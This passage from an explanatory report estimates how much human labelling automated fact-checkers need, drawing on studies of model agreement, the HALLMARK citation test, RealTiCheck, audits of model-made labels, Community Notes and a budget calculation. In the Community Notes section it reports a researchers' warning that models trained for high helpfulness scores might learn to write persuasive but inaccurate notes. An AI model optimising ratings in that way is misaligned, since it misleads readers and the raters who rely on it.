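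There are few figures for how much human labelling this saves in fact verification. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on a similar task, checking whether passages in company accounts meet international accounting rules. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs of a rule and a passage. The models agreed on 56 per cent of the pairs, and analysts labelled almost all of the rest. This saved more than 11,000 human labels, assuming the models were right whenever they agreed.

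The method also sent people a higher share of the rarest and most useful cases. Passages that complied with a rule made up 10.3 per cent of the pairs that went to people, compared with 4.4 per cent of the whole dataset. Akasukpe and colleagues used these human labels to train a classifier that combined the three models' answers with the text. On pairs where the models disagreed, the classifier's weighted F1 was 14.6 points higher than that of a majority vote.

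However, pairs the models disagree on are often hard for people too. On a sample of 161 pairs, two analysts agreed only 65.8 per cent of the time. A developer who selects difficult claims should therefore expect to pay more for each label and to get more errors. The size of the saving is also uncertain without a comparison to a second classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

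Active learning is unsuitable for choosing test claims. A test of the hardest claims would make a system look much worse than it is in ordinary use, so test claims have to be a random sample of the claims the system will receive.

### Four reasons to label again

Otero also expected people to keep labelling new information indefinitely. Four kinds of change could require more labelling, and each calls for different work.

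| What changes | New training labels | Fresh evidence | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Only if the model judges without evidence | Yes | Correct any that are out of date |
| The claims people make | Only for an unfamiliar kind of claim | Yes | Yes, on recent claims |
| The scale or its use | Yes, probably a few hundred | No | Yes, on the new scale |
| The model | Usually not, because the old ones still work | No | Yes, on claims it can't have read |

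When a fact changes, the label on a claim stored alone, such as "Unemployment fell last month", can become wrong. If the dataset stores the claim with its date and the relevant official figures, the label stays correct because it describes how the claim relates to that evidence. Developers can keep using such examples for years to train a model that checks claims against evidence, as long as the model gets the latest figures when it judges a new claim.

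New claims usually need new evidence too. A verifier might need new training for an unfamiliar kind of claim, for example if it was trained only on text and people start sharing misleading charts.

When the rating scale changes, the model needs human labels on the new scale because it has no other way to learn what people now mean by each verdict. A fact-checker that merges False with Pants on Fire can convert all its old labels automatically. But if it splits Half True into "partly accurate" and "accurate but misleading", someone has to review the original claims and relabel them.

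A new model can learn from the same labelled claims as the old one, but the old model's test results are a poor guide to the new one's mistakes. Even a model with the same name may change. On *HALLMARK*, the test of models that check citations, the share of genuine citations that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged as fake rose from 7.2 per cent in May 2026 to 15.4 per cent in September. The researchers reached the model through an outside service, so they can't be sure what had changed, but a developer who tested it only in May would have expected about half as many false alarms as it gave in September.

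### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

If new events make models less accurate, their scores should fall on claims made after the training cutoff. Saju and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. These are accuracies on the claims that each model agreed to judge:

| Model | Claims before the cutoff | Claims after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 72.57% | 80.45% |
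| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.33% | 68.55% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored about 55 per cent on both groups.

The models' better results on newer claims do not show that they can judge new events better than old ones. A claim published after the cutoff may concern something that happened before it. OpenAI may also have updated its models with later information. The models may have responded to style, since false claims can sound less formal or less detailed than true ones. Claims up to 2020 came mostly from an existing dataset and later ones from a feed of published fact-checks, so the mix of true and false claims may also have changed.

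Saju and colleagues followed up with 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025 and used GPT-4o to pick out those about events after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o judged only 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its own cutoff and refused to judge the rest. It was right about 83.5 per cent of those it judged, or about 39 per cent of all 1,970.

*HALLMARK* shows a much clearer decline when models judge newer papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1 per cent of genuine citations in the main test, which mostly used papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9 per cent of genuine citations to papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged between 59.5 and 88.7 per cent of the newer papers. These models seem to have treated unfamiliar papers as fake.

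Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs, wrongly flagged 12.0 per cent and 7.3 per cent of the newer papers, each within a percentage point of its rate on the older ones. Both may have been trained on records of the newer papers. When the researchers asked Opus to name authors from titles alone, the results suggested that it had not memorised the records, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

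A tendency to reject unfamiliar claims could explain the results of both studies. Most claims that fact-checkers examine are false, so a model that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise will often be right about new ones. But it will also wrongly reject every real paper that is new to it. A test of how well a system handles new events therefore needs many true recent claims.

More labels from 2021 would not have helped GPT-5.1 identify which papers appeared in 2025. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced the false alarms, mainly because the models abstained more often. Access to databases alone was not enough either. On the main test, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 47.8 per cent of genuine citations when it could search three databases, because it tended to call a paper fake as soon as one of them had no record of it. Databases also take time to add new papers.

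False alarms take up human time because a person has to check each one before accusing an author. *HALLMARK* calculates that if 2 per cent of citations are fake, even the most precise models raise six to ten flags for every fake they find.

### Claims less than a day old

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested RealTiCheck on claims that had appeared in the previous 24 hours. The system uses language models to search the web for news about a claim and decide whether each source supports it. It accepts the claim if a large enough share of the evidence supports it.

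The quality of the evidence made a large difference on existing datasets. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9 per cent, limiting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7 per cent, and doing both improved it by 19.1 per cent. The complete system reached a macro F1 of 0.81.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 new claims over six days, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's using the evidence available at the time. When RealTiCheck required 75 per cent of the evidence to support a claim, the fact-checkers agreed with 88 per cent of its "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25 per cent gave the best balance between accepting too many claims and too few, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, F1 was 0.87.

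These scores suggest a system can judge many new claims without new training labels. But the F1 for one verdict depends heavily on how common that verdict is. If 71 per cent of the claims were supported, a program that labelled every claim as supported would also score 0.83. The professionals' verdicts were provisional, because more evidence may have appeared the next day.

The study gives an upper limit on the time a quick professional judgement takes. If all seven people had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have spent just under two hours combined on each claim, much less than a published fact-check can take.

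Some fact-checkers already leave most of the work to such systems. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples and left it to check 82 photos from X overnight. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), he praises the results and says they saved hours, but adds that a person still has to validate them. The post gives examples but no error rate.

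### Auditing model-made labels

People can also save time by checking a sample of model-made labels. Yang and colleagues did this in batches, each of which combined one source of problems, one kind of prompt and one model that wrote the proofs:

1. Three models judge each proof, one of them three times. The proof stays in the dataset only if all five judgements agree.
2. People check about 0.5 per cent of the batch. If they agree with fewer than 75 per cent of the labels, the researchers discard the whole batch.
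3. The sample grows to about 1 per cent, where the required agreement is 80 per cent, and then to about 2.5 per cent, where it is 90 per cent.
4. If the batch passes all three rounds, the remaining model-made labels go into the training data unchecked.

Each audit covered at least 30 proofs. Of the 30 batches, 18 passed, with average human agreement of 94.3 per cent. The other 12 failed even though five judgements supported every label in them, so agreement between models did not guarantee a good label.

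Yang and colleagues report that the audit took less than 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. The second figure is hard to reproduce, because their assumed rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs gives 1,045 hours for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of the dataset also needed no such labelling, because it was made up of reference solutions, work based on students' graded papers and deliberately worthless proofs. Labelling the other 15,076 proofs would take about 750 hours at the assumed speed, or 1,570 at the undergraduates' speed, so the audit saved roughly 87 to 94 per cent of the labelling time.

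The method has two weaknesses. It discards every proof on which the models disagree, which removes many of the difficult cases that a new model most needs to learn. Its acceptance rule is also looser than it looks, because if people agree with 27 of 30 labels in a batch, the developer can be 90 per cent confident only that the true rate of agreement is above about 79 per cent.

Some projects check a fixed percentage instead. Wang and colleagues had models label 97,696 posts and people check 1,000 of them, about 1 per cent. They cite simulations in which 1 per cent is enough if human labellers agree with a reliability above 0.7. Their own labellers averaged 0.62, so the rule didn't strictly apply.

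A percentage is a poor guide in any case, because the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of items. One per cent of 100,000 labels is 1,000 items, while one per cent of 2,000 is only 20. If $p$ is the expected accuracy and $d$ is the acceptable margin of error, the number of random items needed for 95 per cent confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

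A random sample of 385 labels is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points. The number needed is nearly the same for a dataset of 20,000 labels as for one of 20 million. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many labels.

That figure covers only overall accuracy. If a tenth of the claims are true, a sample of 385 will contain about 39 true ones. An accuracy of 90 per cent on those has a margin of error of more than 9 points, so a developer who cares about false alarms should check extra true claims. Each language also needs its own sample.

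The auditors also have to be more accurate than the labels they check, because their own random errors would make good labels look worse.

### Community Notes as a continuing supply

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to misleading posts, collects new human judgements every day. Contributors write notes and rate other people's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system then looks for notes that people with different views both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula, which predicts how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

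$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.5, all users are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and $f_u$ is 1 for one political side and −1 for the other. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, then $f_n = 0.5$ explains the ratings completely and the note's score is 0. If both sides rate it 1, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, and the score is 0.5. The system shows a note to everyone if its score is above about 0.4, so it would show only the second note.

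*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose updated data run to June 2026, counts 2.75 million notes, which is close to Otero's estimate. But only 9.4 per cent have the status "helpful", and 87.1 per cent still need more ratings, so at most a few hundred thousand notes across all languages have a clear positive result.

Even helpfulness ratings on notes are not quite truth labels. A note rated helpful usually means that the post is misleading, so the data contain many more misleading claims than accurate ones. A post without a note may be accurate, or nobody may have examined it. A note's helpfulness and accuracy can also differ, although medical professionals judged 97 per cent of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate.

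The main limit is now the time people have to rate notes. In September 2025 X began to accept notes written by AI systems, and the number of helpful notes per day has since grown by 86 per cent. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be classed as helpful. More than half of the undecided notes have fewer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a separate AI writer whose notes were classed as helpful less often than human ones (13 against 18 per cent), partly because they arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

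Miller and colleagues try to use fewer ratings. Their own AI writer predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, rejects weak drafts, and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52 per cent of the helpful notes while using 22 per cent of the ratings. Other developers could also save human time by asking for more opinions only while a result is in doubt.

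The writer also includes a version of the language model Grok trained on the community's feedback. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, had warned that models trained for high helpfulness scores might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Experiments with RLHF give good reason to take that risk seriously. X also does not allow outside developers to use its content to train foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots.

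The supply is also slow and uneven. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes take a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours to be rated helpful. Notes are also less likely to reach a decision in languages that have fewer of them. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of languages, puts the share that reached a decision either way at about 14 per cent in languages with more than 1,000 notes and 10 per cent in those with 100 to 999. Volunteers may not stay, either. Of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 per cent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

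Reusing notes would reduce the need for new ones. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, another network, for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X during one week in May 2026. They found 140 of them, in 916 posts. For 48 per cent of those posts, the note was already available when the post appeared. An automatic system found about 70 per cent of known matches, but roughly a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong, so people would still have to check them. Checking whether an old note fits a new post should take much less time than investigating the claim again.

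### A yearly budget for one system

Suppose an organisation runs an evidence-based verifier that judges 50,000 English-language political claims a year with about 90 per cent accuracy. The verifier gives each claim one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Suppose also that each new label takes one hour of professional work, including any second opinion, and that an hour costs $50. The fact-checkers in the RealTiCheck study took less than two hours per claim, so one hour is plausible but may be too low.

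| Work | Claims | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set, with evidence and dates | 2,000 | 2,000 | Assumed, from experiments in which 450 to 5,000 labels were useful |
| Audit of 385 random claims every quarter | 1,540 | 1,540 | Size calculated for a margin of 3 points, frequency assumed |
| Training labels for new kinds of claim | 300 | 300 | Assumed |
| Claims on which an old and a new model disagree | 200 | 200 | Assumed: two new models a year, 100 claims each |
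| Rechecking old test labels for changed facts | 500 | 125 | Assumed: 15 minutes each |

The first training set costs $100,000, and everything else takes 2,165 hours a year, which costs about $108,000. At 1,700 working hours per person per year (also an assumption), that is work for about 1.3 people. The system needs 4,040 new labels in its first year, less than 0.2 per cent of three million.

The audits account for most of the ongoing labelling hours. Running one audit a year instead of four would cut the yearly total to 1,010 hours, but a fault like the rise in Opus's false alarms could go unnoticed for months. A margin of 1.5 points would raise the total to about 6,800 hours. The organisation can test each new model on the latest quarter's claims without extra labelling, as long as it has not trained the model on them. A second language would need another set of audits, although some of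 the training might carry over.

These figures cover labelling only. If the organisation also had a person spend five minutes approving each of the 50,000 verdicts before publication, the approvals would take about 4,200 hours a year, nearly twice as long as all the labelling after the first training set.
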